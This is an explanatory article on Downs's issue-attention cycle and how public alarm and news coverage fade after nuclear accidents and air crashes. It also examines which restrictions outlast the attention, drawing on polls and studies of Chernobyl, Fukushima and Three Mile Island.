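# How public alarm fades after technology disasters, and which restrictions outlast it

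## What is the issue-attention cycle?

The issue-attention cycle is a pattern in which public interest in a problem rises suddenly, stays high briefly and then declines, although the problem remains largely unsolved. The American economist Anthony Downs described it in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), an essay about how long Americans would keep caring about pollution. Political scientists who study disasters still use the idea because the reaction to an accident with a dangerous technology often follows a similar pattern.

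After a reactor accident or an air crash, news coverage surges, many people come to see the technology as more dangerous, and politicians promise to act. Much of this usually fades within months, but some of the restrictions that governments adopt in the meantime last far longer. Italy shut its last nuclear power stations in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, and had still not replaced them decades later. Other restrictions disappear almost as fast as the news coverage. Public alarm alone therefore cannot explain why some restrictions last.

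### The five stages

Downs divided the cycle into five stages, and Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints his description of them. He thought the stages varied in length from issue to issue but almost always came in the same order. American concern about pollution around 1970 illustrates each stage.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts may already be alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs believed conditions are usually far worse at this stage than they are by the time the public takes an interest. He saw pollution as an example, since American attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment had.

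Downs called the next stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, or some other cause, makes people suddenly aware of the problem and alarmed by it, but also confident that society can solve it fairly soon. A sceptical student writer described this mood in *Ecology is a dodge*, published in The Harvard Crimson in April 1970. The press was telling students that the Vietnam War was out and the environment was in, and one person quoted in the article expected every firm to want an ecologist.

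The third stage, which follows the enthusiasm, is realising the cost of significant progress. Solving the problem would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, partly because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars, for example, cause much of the smog but also take people where they want to go. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* quotes John Swearingen, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, complaining of a public "reluctance to pay even a modest share of the cost" of pollution control. As an oil executive, he had an interest in saying so, but High Country News, which had no such interest, made the same complaint. Its *Environment beyond easy answers* noted that polls ranked the environment as a high national priority but that there was no general willingness to share the cost.

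Interest now declines gradually. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of their minds, and others get bored. Downs thought most people felt a mixture of the three. Meanwhile, another issue is usually reaching its own stage of alarmed discovery. In January 1973, *Ecology for the People*, from Science for the People, a magazine of politically radical scientists, already called environmental concern the dominant issue of "not too long ago".

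The last stage is the post-problem stage, a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, reviewed a decade of polls in *Environment an enduring concern* and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked them for the biggest problems.

The example fits neatly because Downs drew the cycle from this case. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs relied on his own perception and measured nothing. Gupta (2015) reviews the later studies that tested his propositions.

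### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and wrote that they generally share three characteristics to some degree. He had chronic social ills such as poverty and racism in mind, so whether the cycle applies to a reactor accident or an air crash depends on how well the event fits those characteristics.

For a problem to go through the cycle, most people must suffer much less from it than some minority does, usually less than 15 per cent of the population by Downs's estimate. Reactor accidents and air crashes easily meet this condition. A reactor accident directly harms people who live near enough to need evacuation, or whose land and food the fallout contaminates, and an air crash kills the people on board and bereaves their families. Fear can spread much further than harm. Anyone with a plane ticket can imagine being on the next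 flight, and people far from a damaged reactor have no way of checking their own exposure. But Downs argued that only direct suffering keeps attention fixed on a problem, and most of these people go back to daily lives that the accident has not changed.

His next condition is that the suffering comes from arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Reactors supply electricity to millions of customers and income to utilities, while aircraft supply travel. The two cases start to differ here because the politics depend on who would lose from the particular restriction under discussion. No government would ban flying. Grounding a single model has little effect on most passengers, who can fly on another, but it costs the manufacturer and the airlines that own the aircraft a great deal. A country that closes its reactors can replace their electricity with power from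 gas or coal, and the public pays later through its bills. So the realisation of cost that Downs expected should come at different speeds and to different people.

Finally, the problem must have no intrinsically exciting qualities, or must have lost them. Downs wrote that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment" (quoted in Simonpoli's study guide to the cycle), so a subject that is no longer dramatic loses out to one that still is. His example was the urban riots of the 1960s, in which public interest fell sharply once television stopped showing them every night. Both sorts of accident are spectacular in their first days and meet this condition only later. In The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), the political scientist Danny Hayes observed that journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events hold their attention.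 A single crash produces few new events between the recovery of the wreckage and the investigators' report, while a damaged reactor may produce them for weeks.

By Downs's account, both should pass through the cycle, a lone air crash probably faster. But Peters and Hogwood warned that issues that begin with an external crisis cannot be expected to follow the same course as those Downs had in mind. Their example was the Second World War, which was not going to fade from public attention through boredom. An accident falls somewhere in between, because the event ends, usually quickly, but the risk of another remains.

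### Attention, alarm, opinion and policy

People who say that concern about an accident has "faded" may mean any of several things. Four quantities need separate names.

| Term | What it is | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much people and the media notice an issue | News coverage, searches, polls on the "most important problem" |
| Alarm | How dangerous people judge a technology to be | Polls on safety, worry or support |
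| Policy opinion | What people want the government to do | Polls on particular measures, such as a ban |
| Policy | What governments actually require or forbid | Statutes, licences, rules, orders |

Public attention to a problem and opinion about policy can change independently. Pollution dropped off the lists of biggest problems, but Resources for the Future found that support for protecting the environment had held up in the same polls.

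School shootings in the United States reliably attract news coverage and political attention but seldom lead to new policy, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *During Disaster*, a study of how far the COVID-19 pandemic resembled other disasters. Their explanation is that when a subject is bitterly contested, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other's.

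Policy activity can also peak before public concern. Peters and Hogwood compared reorganisations of the US federal government with Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem. In social welfare, reorganisation peaked in the 1960s, a decade before public concern.

People often confuse attention with alarm. Someone may believe nuclear power is dangerous but go years without thinking about it. A poll about safety will detect that alarm, but a count of newspaper articles will miss it. The anniversary of an accident can increase coverage without making anyone more afraid. A fall in coverage after an accident is therefore weak evidence that people have come to think the technology is safe.

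### What stays behind

Downs is best known for describing how public interest in a problem declines, but he also described what can remain in the post-problem stage. Governments may create new institutions, programmes and policies while interest is at its height, and he wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has turned elsewhere. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in its War on Poverty in the 1960s. By 1972 poverty had faded as a central issue, but the office was still running programmes, on far less money than it would have taken to reduce poverty decisively.

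The example became weaker when Congress replaced the office with a successor agency in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981. Peters and Hogwood offer better, though indirect, support. They collected 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government founded, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In the five policy areas where they compared such activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. This suggests that government does not go back to ignoring a subject once it has taken it up. But the count includes abolitions, and an area can stay busy while the particular body that people demanded at the height of their alarm disappears.

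Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never said whether the public realises the cost of a solution before or after the government responds. If the cost becomes plain only when officials start to apply a new law, the surge of interest has already produced programmes and agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct", and opponents must assemble a majority to get rid of them. If the cost becomes plain before the government responds, opponents need only wait for public interest to fade.

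A settled policy area may be hard to change for other reasons too. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) summarises the idea of a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones introduced the idea in 1993. Policy monopolies can keep a policy unchanged for long periods, whether or not it includes a restriction.

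### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book on how issues reach the government agenda. He meant a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws official attention to a problem. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Thomas Birkland, call this definition imprecise and prefer the one Birkland gave in 1997. He limited the term to events that are sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. These events also concentrate the harm on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of them at virtually the same time. Birkland spoke of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a given disaster will attract.

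In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to expand the issue or contain it.

A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. In Kingdon's account, it opens when three normally separate things come together: a problem that has people's attention, a workable solution, and policymakers with both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that the solution may have to exist before the problem becomes prominent, because attention often shifts to another subject before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone has had the chance to use them.

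Policymakers used a window for change after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed the rules on preventing and responding to spills. They cite other research that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open as experience of the same failure builds up. They also caution that a new law may do little beyond sending more money to existing bodies.

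### The hypothesis

Downs's remark and the idea of the window together lead to the claim that a restriction lasts only if it is institutionalised before attention fades. A restriction here means a ban, moratorium, grounding, licensing condition or safety rule that limits the use of a technology. It is institutionalised when a statute, a standing body or a routine procedure fixes it in place, so that ending it takes a deliberate decision.

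Downs held that what governments build at the peak will persist. The hypothesis is the converse, that if something persists, governments must have built it before the peak was over. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, and the fate of the Office of Economic Opportunity counts only against Downs's claim.

A stricter version of the claim, which evidence could refute, is that a restriction that follows a technology disaster is still in force five years after the accident only if a legislature or regulator institutionalised it before attention had returned to near its pre-accident baseline. The half-life of attention, the time it takes for the rise above the baseline to fall by half, helps to estimate when attention is near the baseline. Five years is arbitrary, though most waves of attention are long over by then.

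A restriction would count against the hypothesis if it lasted with nothing more behind it than a minister's announcement or a company's promise, or if it lasted despite gaining its legal form only after attention had faded. A single clear example of either would refute the strict version, and a fair number would refute even the looser claim that early institutionalisation is the usual route. A law passed at the peak of attention and repealed two years later would not refute the hypothesis, although it would show that speed is not enough. Whoever classifies the cases has to judge each restriction by its legal form on the day it took effect, because if everything that lasted is counted as institutionalised, no case could refute the hypothesis.

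Even a perfect record would leave some doubt about whether a law lasts because of when it was passed. An accident that turns a whole country against a weak industry may lead to both a quick law and very little pressure to repeal it later, in which case its timing would not be the reason it lasted. Comparisons between countries that reacted to the same accident help test this, as do cases in which the industry stayed strong.

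Most of the evidence comes from four disasters. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and spread fallout over much of Europe. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the first off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

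## Why does public alarm fade, and does it always?

Downs attributed the decline of public interest to discouragement, avoidance and boredom, and to newer issues that crowd out the old one. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms, some to explain why people stop paying attention to an accident and others to explain why they stop fearing the technology. Attention falls after nearly every accident. Alarm often falls with it, but in some countries alarm has lasted for years.

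### Competition between problems

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource. They argued that each "public arena", such as a newspaper or a parliament, has a carrying capacity that limits how many problems it can deal with at once. When one problem gets in, another usually drops out. A problem also needs a steady supply of drama to keep its place. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, summarise the resulting hierarchy. A few problems gain celebrity status, a larger group keeps some attention through the work of professionals, activists and interest groups, and most remain marginal.

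If this is right, how long an accident stays in the news should depend much more on what else is happening than on how dangerous the technology is. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, describe a case that fits. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a genetically modified maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Kraft Foods recalled the shells, and other companies recalled millions of boxes. Press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record, but was still modest compared with coverage of other science and food stories. Nisbet and Huge attribute this partly to the close presidential race and the disputed vote count in Florida. The story might have faded without the election too, since the only suspected harm was an allergy.

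Competition explains why attention falls. For alarm to fall with it, something has to link the two.

### Easily recalled events

People judge an event to be more likely the more easily they can recall examples of it, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. Heavy coverage makes an accident easy to recall, so the technology seems more dangerous. As coverage declines, examples come to mind less readily and the fear shrinks, even if engineers have changed nothing. Alarm should therefore rise again with an anniversary, a film or another accident.

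Coverage of Fukushima differed greatly between countries. *Nuclear Accidents and Public Opinion*, a lecture by the Cardiff University psychologist Poortinga, gives counts of newspaper statements on whether the accident showed nuclear energy to be uncontrollable. German newspapers carried 35 and British newspapers nine, and nearly all the statements in both countries agreed that it did. Germany also reacted far more strongly, as the heuristic would suggest, but it had elections coming and a long history of opposition to nuclear power.

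The British reaction is harder to explain this way, because opposition to nuclear power there fell after Fukushima, when the accident was easiest to recall. What people think an accident proves seems to matter more than what they remember of it. Research on Chernobyl summarised by Poortinga found that supporters of nuclear power tended to see the accident as an isolated case, while opponents took it as evidence that the technology was inherently unsafe and became even more negative. Supporters can more easily blame a faraway accident on local conditions, and many Britons could reason that their country does not have tsunamis.

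### Costs and official reassurance

Downs himself argued that alarm fades as people realize what they would have to give up to solve the problem. If he is right, enthusiasm for a restriction should weaken most where people depend on the technology.

The evidence for the cost mechanism is mixed. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) compared 28 countries, excluding Japan. Countries with their own reactors lost less support for nuclear power after Fukushima than countries without any. But countries that had run reactors for longer lost more support, and the nuclear share of a country's energy made no statistically significant difference. These results also concern the initial drop in support, while the cost mechanism is about what happens later.

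People may change their minds about a policy because the alternative seems worse, yet remain as alarmed as before. In British focus groups in 2002, participants resisted a simple choice between nuclear power and climate change. One compared it to choosing between hitting a truck and hitting a tree. The tree was possibly better, he said, but he still did not want to hit it. Poortinga calls this attitude "reluctant acceptance". Someone who holds it may tell a pollster that new reactors are acceptable and still think they are dangerous.

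The political scientist Murray Edelman proposed a different reason why the public goes quiet. His *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), on business regulation, distinguishes people's interest in tangible benefits from their interest in symbols that suggest someone has dealt with a threat. A new law or commission can reassure people even if it does little else, and Edelman cited studies finding that regulatory statutes often failed to deliver what they promised. *Symbolic Policy*, a more recent academic book, examines the same theme in European governments' responses to Covid-19 and in France after the 2015 terrorist attacks.

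On this account, alarm should drop soon after a visible official action, whether or not the action reduces the danger. It should last longer where the government does nothing or people distrust it, as in Japan after Fukushima. A Japanese inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was "clearly man-made" and described collusion and complacency, and people demonstrated against plans to restart reactors.

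Edelman's idea that passing a law can itself calm people complicates the hypothesis that a restriction lasts only if governments fix it in place before attention fades. Attention may fade because the law passed, and the order of events would look the same as if legislators had acted just before attention faded on its own.

### Declining vigilance

In *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, the American sociologist Freudenburg (1992) described a slower process he called "atrophy of vigilance", in which organisations that run or regulate dangerous technologies become less cautious. He gave three reasons for it. People get complacent and bored when nothing goes wrong. Managers under pressure to save money cut whatever seems peripheral, and safety is almost never an organisation's main purpose. Staff also come to care more about budgets and routines than about the goals these were meant to serve.

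Freudenburg's main example was the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Over more than a decade, more than 8,000 tankers had passed through the Alaskan port of Valdez without a catastrophe. In that time the Coast Guard reduced its radar staff there from 60 to 36, and the company running the oil terminal disbanded its emergency response team. Freudenburg suspected that the years without a catastrophe had helped to cause the spill. He also noted that if the precautions had prevented it, nobody would have known.

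Vigilance should then fall a little with each uneventful year and jump after the next accident. Freudenburg drew this as a curve to illustrate the logic, without plotting data. A near miss could raise or lower vigilance, since managers may read it as a warning or as proof that the existing precautions work.

Applying the idea to the public is a further step, since the public has no safety budgets to cut. It is plausible, because people who live near a reactor for twenty years without incident also have less and less reason to think about it. But an organisation's vigilance and the public's alarm can decline at different speeds. A regulator may still be cautious long after voters have lost interest, or voters may still be worried after the regulator has relaxed.

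### Three expectations after a nuclear accident

From this work, researchers who study nuclear accidents have drawn three rival expectations, which Poortinga compares. In a rebound, opposition jumps and opinion quickly returns to normal. In lasting change, the accident moves opinion to a new level and it stays there. In atrophy, alarm wears off gradually over years without another accident.

British support for nuclear power rebounded within months of Fukushima, if it fell at all. In 2008, Poortinga and his colleagues had predicted that support for new reactors would "change dramatically" after another major accident anywhere in the world, because Britons had accepted nuclear power so reluctantly. Poortinga now suspects that the accident prompted people to think about what nuclear power was for, and that the argument from climate change won some of them over. He calls this a possible "Monbiot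 effect", after the environmental writer George Monbiot, who announced that Fukushima had moved him from being neutral about nuclear power to supporting it.

Public opinion in the United States seems to have changed more lastingly after Three Mile Island, since a majority opposed nuclear power in the 1980s. But American support had been falling since the mid-1970s, and according to the studies that Bauer and colleagues review, the accident reinforced that trend and did not start it. In France and Sweden, support for nuclear power rose after the same accident. After Chernobyl, opposition rose across Europe and then returned to its long-term trend, but in the Netherlands a study that questioned people in three waves found that the image of nuclear power as catastrophic had become dominant.

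Atrophy could explain why support for nuclear power recovered around the world between the late 1980s and 2011, a period with no accident on the scale of Chernobyl. But from the mid-1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency and others promoted nuclear power as an answer to global warming, and people may have responded to that argument as much as to the lack of accidents on that scale.

The expectations are more compatible than they look, because they concern different lengths of time and different people. Polls may show that opinion has rebounded after six months in one country but is still at its new level after ten years in another. None of the expectations accounts for the possibility that the public's reaction was partly formed before the accident.

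### The memory of earlier accidents

Bauer and colleagues argue that how a country responds to a distant accident depends on what its people remember of earlier ones. They call this "cultural memory", meaning the shared images and stories that a society uses to make sense of new events. Most people never experience a foreign accident directly, so they interpret it through the images and stories they already have.

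An earlier study by Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) explained reactions in 42 countries by factors such as distance from Fukushima, the number of reactors and press freedom. It relied on a poll, taken within about a month of the accident, that asked people how their opinion had changed. Bauer and colleagues objected that people overestimate such changes in hindsight. They used polls from before and after the accident instead, and found that distance had no statistically significant effect on the change in opinion.

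Acceptance here is the share of people in favour of nuclear power among those who took a side. The median drop was 0.11 after Three Mile Island, 0.33 after Chernobyl and 0.17 after Fukushima. In the 11 countries with figures for both Chernobyl and Fukushima, the two drops correlated at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Italy reacted most strongly to both accidents. Finland, where public debate sharply distinguished Finnish from Japanese technology, had the smallest drop after Fukushima.

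This correlation is striking, but it rests on only 11 countries. It would also appear without memory playing any part if some lasting feature of a country, such as a strong anti-nuclear movement or a sensational press, produced a large reaction each time. Reactions to Three Mile Island do not fit the pattern. They were unrelated to reactions to Fukushima, and Bauer and colleagues attribute this to fading memory. But they were also almost unrelated to reactions to Chernobyl (a correlation of 0.08), which happened only seven years later, when people can hardly have forgotten. Perhaps Three Mile Island was too distant, and did too little visible damage, to leave much of a memory.

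The evidence is weaker for another part of the model, in which the rise in support between 1996 and 2010 affects the response to Fukushima. Across 31 countries, a stronger rise went with a slightly smaller drop in support after the accident, but in the narrower sets of 23 and 11 countries it went with a clearly larger drop.

If the main idea is right, polls may show alarm back at its baseline even though the next accident would revive it faster, or more strongly, than in a country without that history.

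### Why some events have more force

The mechanisms described so far explain how alarm declines, but accidents also differ in how much alarm they cause at first. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and concluded that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics.

Visible harm is one reason alarm does not always fade. The *Exxon Valdez* fouled nearly a thousand miles of shoreline, and outrage at the damage broke the fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. The accident at Three Mile Island left little to photograph, and people could argue over whether it had hurt anyone.

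The state of the debate before a disaster also matters. Americans were already divided over nuclear power before Three Mile Island, and each side could fit the accident into what it believed. Birkland found that the accident had less concrete results than the oil spill.

Birkland argued in a 1998 article that what follows an event depends partly on how the policy community (the interest groups and officials who regularly deal with the subject) is organised. A group that already has members, contacts and a proposal can use an accident at once. Without such a group, the accident may lead only to news coverage.

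The StarLink case shows that a prepared group is not enough to bring about major regulatory change. The campaigners had commissioned the laboratory test themselves and picked out a receptive reporter. But regulators had long confined the official debate to a narrow range of short-term health and environmental questions, and editors gave the story mainly to business and science reporters. Nisbet and Huge judge that the regulatory change that followed was incremental at most.

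Birkland's factors help compare accidents but are hard to weigh against each other. Chernobyl's radiation was invisible, yet Europeans reacted to it far more than they had to Three Mile Island. Fallout had reached their own countries, and opposition to nuclear power grew most where the dose was highest. Invisible harm may alarm people a good deal if officials tell them not to eat vegetables.

### A test of the cycle

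All this assumes Downs was right about the general pattern. Peters and Hogwood used their count of changes to US federal organisations to test whether the pattern holds for issues other than the environment. They chose this measure because founding or abolishing an agency takes an explicit decision, whereas a budget can grow by inertia.

They compared the count with 79 of Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1935 to 1981, in which twelve policy areas appeared. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas and in the following decade in four. Social welfare was the exception. If the two peaks were unrelated, and each equally likely to fall in any of the five decades, activity would on average peak in the same decade as concern or the next in about four of the twelve areas, not eleven.

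The link with public concern is looser when only new organisations are counted. Their numbers peaked at the same time as public concern in five areas, after it in four and before it in three. Much of the later activity consisted of replacements. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood suggest that governments that do a great deal in a short time inevitably make mistakes, which they then have to fix.

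This supports Downs's broad claim that attention comes in waves, at different times for different subjects, and that government responds. But government activity does not fade in step with public interest, and in four areas it had yet to peak. This weakens the view that nothing can happen once the public has moved on, although Peters and Hogwood counted reorganisations of every kind rather than restrictions on technology.

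Their data are grouped by decade, but alarm after an accident can rise and fall within a single year, so the data cannot show much about the stages themselves. Organisations are also an imperfect measure of policy. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, changed its whole approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure.

### Is the cycle only a description?

According to Nisbet and Huge, many researchers fault Downs for describing the cycle without explaining what drives it, for ignoring how people define an issue, and for overlooking competition from other issues. The last complaint is a little unfair, since Downs did mention newer problems taking over.

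A more serious difficulty is that the stages are flexible. Downs gave them no fixed length, so attention can fall over a month or over five years and still fit the cycle. A renewed surge also fits, because he allowed for occasional revivals in the post-problem stage. Peters and Hogwood add that he was unclear about which problems the cycle covers, since he refers in one place to "most key domestic problems" and says in another that not all major social problems go through it. A case that does not fit can therefore be treated as an exception.

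The best reply is to keep the cycle as an outline, explain it with the mechanisms, and stop using its stages to make predictions. Nisbet and Huge try to do this. In their model, attention is low while administrative agencies handle an issue, because scientists and industry argue in technical terms and specialist reporters cover the debate. Attention rises when the issue moves to Congress or the White House, where more groups can take part, the arguments become more dramatic and political journalists take over the coverage. After some deliberation, politicians adopt a temporary solution and hand the details back to the agencies, and attention falls again.

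Such a model can be tested in ways that Downs's stages cannot. Attention should stay high while the issue remains in an openly political setting and drop after politicians delegate it, even if no other news competes with it. Nisbet and Huge applied the model to 25 years of coverage of plant biotechnology in The New York Times and The Washington Post. But plant biotechnology never became a major controversy in the United States, so it is a weak test of the model for issues that do.

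Researchers can also test Downs's claim that interest fades before the problem is solved if they measure attention against a baseline. Coverage that stayed high for years after an accident, until the government had removed the danger, would count against the claim.

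## How fast does alarm fade, and how is that measured?

How fast alarm fades depends heavily on what researchers count. News coverage of a disaster often returns to normal within two weeks. After Chernobyl, the share of Britons who wanted to stop generating nuclear power took most of a year to return to its earlier level. American communities buy more flood insurance after a flood, and some of that increase lasts nearly a decade. A few kinds of alarm fell for some months and then rose again.

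### The half-life of a British poll

The simplest model of fading is an exponential curve, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. It assumes that the rise above the baseline shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time:

excess(t) = excess(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Here excess(0) is the height of the rise above the baseline at the peak, excess(t) is what remains of it after a time t, and h is the half-life. Half the rise is left after one half-life, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Rearranging the formula gives the half-life from any two readings:

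h = t ÷ log₂(excess(0) ÷ excess(t))

An exponential decay curve never quite reaches the baseline, so researchers who use one need a rule for when alarm has faded. If the rule is that only a tenth of the rise remains, alarm takes about 3.3 half-lives to fade.

Gallup's British polls are a useful example of how alarm faded after Chernobyl, because Gallup had asked the same question shortly before the accident. In January 1986, 22 per cent of people wanted Britain to stop generating nuclear power. The share was 36 per cent in May, 26 per cent in November and 22 per cent in March 1987 (Connie de Boer and Ineke Catsburg, *Public Opinion Quarterly*, 1988). The question measures policy opinion, but a jump like this just after an accident is also a reasonable sign of alarm.

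The figure was 14 points above its January level in May and 4 points above it six months later. Assuming exponential decay, the excess halved 1.81 times (log₂(14/4)) in those six months, which gives a half-life of about 3.3 months. The model predicts 23.7 per cent for March 1987, and Gallup found 22.

That is a good match but a weak test. An exponential curve can always be drawn through two readings, so only the March poll could have contradicted it. A straight line passes the same test, since opposition falling by the same number of points each month would have been back at 22 per cent by March.

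Sampling error makes the 3.3-month estimate much less precise than it looks. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people each time, as national polls commonly do, the true share in November could have been between about 23 and 29 per cent. The half-life would be 1.6 months at the lower figure and six months at the higher one. Allowing for error in the January and May polls as well widens the range to roughly one to six and a half months.

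The baseline, here a single poll, matters almost as much. If the true level before the accident was 20 per cent, the half-life becomes 4.2 months, and if it was 24 per cent, 2.3 months. An average of several earlier polls would be steadier, but it can mislead if opinion was already moving. *Public responses to Chernobyl*, by the sociologist Renn, compares West German support for nuclear power of 29 per cent just after the accident with 52 per cent in 1982. Some of that 23-point drop may have happened in the four years before Chernobyl, and there would be no reason to expect that part to reverse.

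### Questions that gave a different answer

Gallup's British series also included a question about a nuclear plant in the respondent's own area. Opposition rose from 45 per cent to 64 per cent after Chernobyl and fell back to 50 per cent, a similar recovery, but then rose again. In December 1987, more than a year and a half after the accident, it was 59 per cent, 14 points above its starting level.

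No single half-life fits the changes in opposition. When opposition had fallen to 50 per cent, nearly two half-lives had apparently passed, but a curve drawn only through the peak and the December reading has a half-life of more than three years. The nine-point rebound is also too large to attribute to sampling error, at least with samples of about 1,000.

Perhaps the two questions differ in what respondents would have to give up. Ending nuclear generation would affect everyone's electricity, whereas opposing a nearby plant requires little sacrifice. Opposition also stayed high in the United States on a similar question. According to Renn, 45 per cent of Americans opposed a plant in their neighbourhood in 1976, 60 per cent in 1979 and 70 per cent in May 1986, and later polls had found no significant fall.

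Wording can also change the size of the initial rise. Another British survey, which Renn reports, counted people who wanted no more nuclear stations together with those who wanted to close the existing ones. Their combined share rose from 53 per cent in March 1986 to 75 per cent in May, an increase of 22 points, compared with 14 points on Gallup's question.

Answers to questions that seem to ask about the same fear can move in opposite directions. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compares surveys from before and after the accident. McDaniels happened to have questioned 22 mid-career students in Pittsburgh in early April 1986 for another project, and he questioned 19 students from the same programme in late May. On a seven-point scale, their average dread of nuclear power rose from 5.36 to 5.84. Their rating of its severity, meaning how certain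 they were that a mishap would be fatal, fell from 5.52 to 4.84. McDaniels thought this fall was in keeping with the small number of deaths documented by then. The samples are far too small to be conclusive, and the difference in dread just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, a researcher who had used only the severity scale might have concluded that Chernobyl made people less alarmed.

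"Most important problem" polls avoid some of these difficulties because respondents name the problem themselves. But they measure only what has most of people's attention, so the number who name nuclear power can fall when prices rise, even if nobody's opinion of reactors has changed. Few people name any one technology even after an accident, so these polls are better suited to tracking broad subjects over long periods, as Peters and Hogwood did.

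### Following the same people

Gallup's polls reported only the net change in opinion. If one person in ten turned against nuclear power while another one in ten came back to it, overall support would not change. A panel survey can detect both shifts because it questions the same people each time.

In *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, Verplanken (1989) surveyed a sample of Dutch citizens two months before the accident and one, six and nineteen months after it. Their attitudes were more hostile to nuclear power at one month and had partly recovered at six. By the last survey, at the end of 1987, they were more antinuclear than at any earlier point. Had the study ended at six months, it would have looked like another case of fading alarm.

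Other answers from the same people help to explain the reversal. They thought a catastrophic accident in a Dutch plant was far more probable after Chernobyl than before, and their estimates rose steadily until the end of 1987, even while their overall attitude was softening. Their belief in the benefits of nuclear power did not change at first but weakened later. Their fear of a catastrophe also became more closely tied to their overall attitude. So the recovery in attitude at six months may have been real, even though people thought a catastrophe was increasingly likely.

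Answers in the Dutch panel and to the British question about local plants both became more hostile towards the end of 1987. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it makes either result harder to dismiss as an accident of one survey.

Verplanken also found only a weak relationship between how much people's attitudes had changed and how much they thought their attitudes had changed. This supports Bauer and colleagues' objection to polls that ask people how an accident has changed their minds.

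Panel surveys have their own weaknesses. People drop out, and those who stay may not be typical. Being asked about reactor accidents four times may also make people think about them more than they otherwise would.

### Eleven countries after Chernobyl

Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, collected polls from ten Western countries and Yugoslavia, taken just before the Chernobyl accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 points in France and 6 in the United States. A year later it had fallen substantially everywhere but had not returned to its old level in any country. Overall, almost half of the added opposition remained, which implies a half-life of just under a year.

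That is more than three times as long as the half-life from Gallup's British series, and Britain is one of the 11 countries. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Hohenemser and Renn used surveys on whether people favoured or opposed the *further development* of nuclear power, which 65 per cent of Britons already opposed before Chernobyl. Someone who wanted to keep the existing stations but build no more counts as an opponent in these surveys but not in Gallup's. It would make sense if people stopped wanting to close every station after a few months but opposed new reactors for longer.

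Alarm faded even more slowly in Yugoslavia. Opposition rose from 42 per cent to 78 per cent three months after the accident, and a year after the accident it was still 24 points above its starting level. The decline between those two readings implies that the increase had a half-life of about 15 months.

The correlation between a country's average radiation dose and its rise in opposition was 0.82 just after the accident and still 0.79 a year later. The dose may therefore have affected how much alarm there was more than how quickly it faded, but the scatter is considerable and the data cover only 11 countries.

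### News coverage and online searches

Attention fades much faster. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 online articles from the areas around 12 American disasters and attacks between 2019 and 2025, including the Maui wildfires and the Uvalde school shooting. For each event, they counted the articles published from a week before it to 30 days after. About 3 per cent of the articles appeared on an ordinary day. On average, coverage peaked on the fifth day at 8 per cent for disasters and 9 per cent for attacks, and returned to its ordinary level after ten days. That decline, about five days from the peak, implies a half-life of a day or two.

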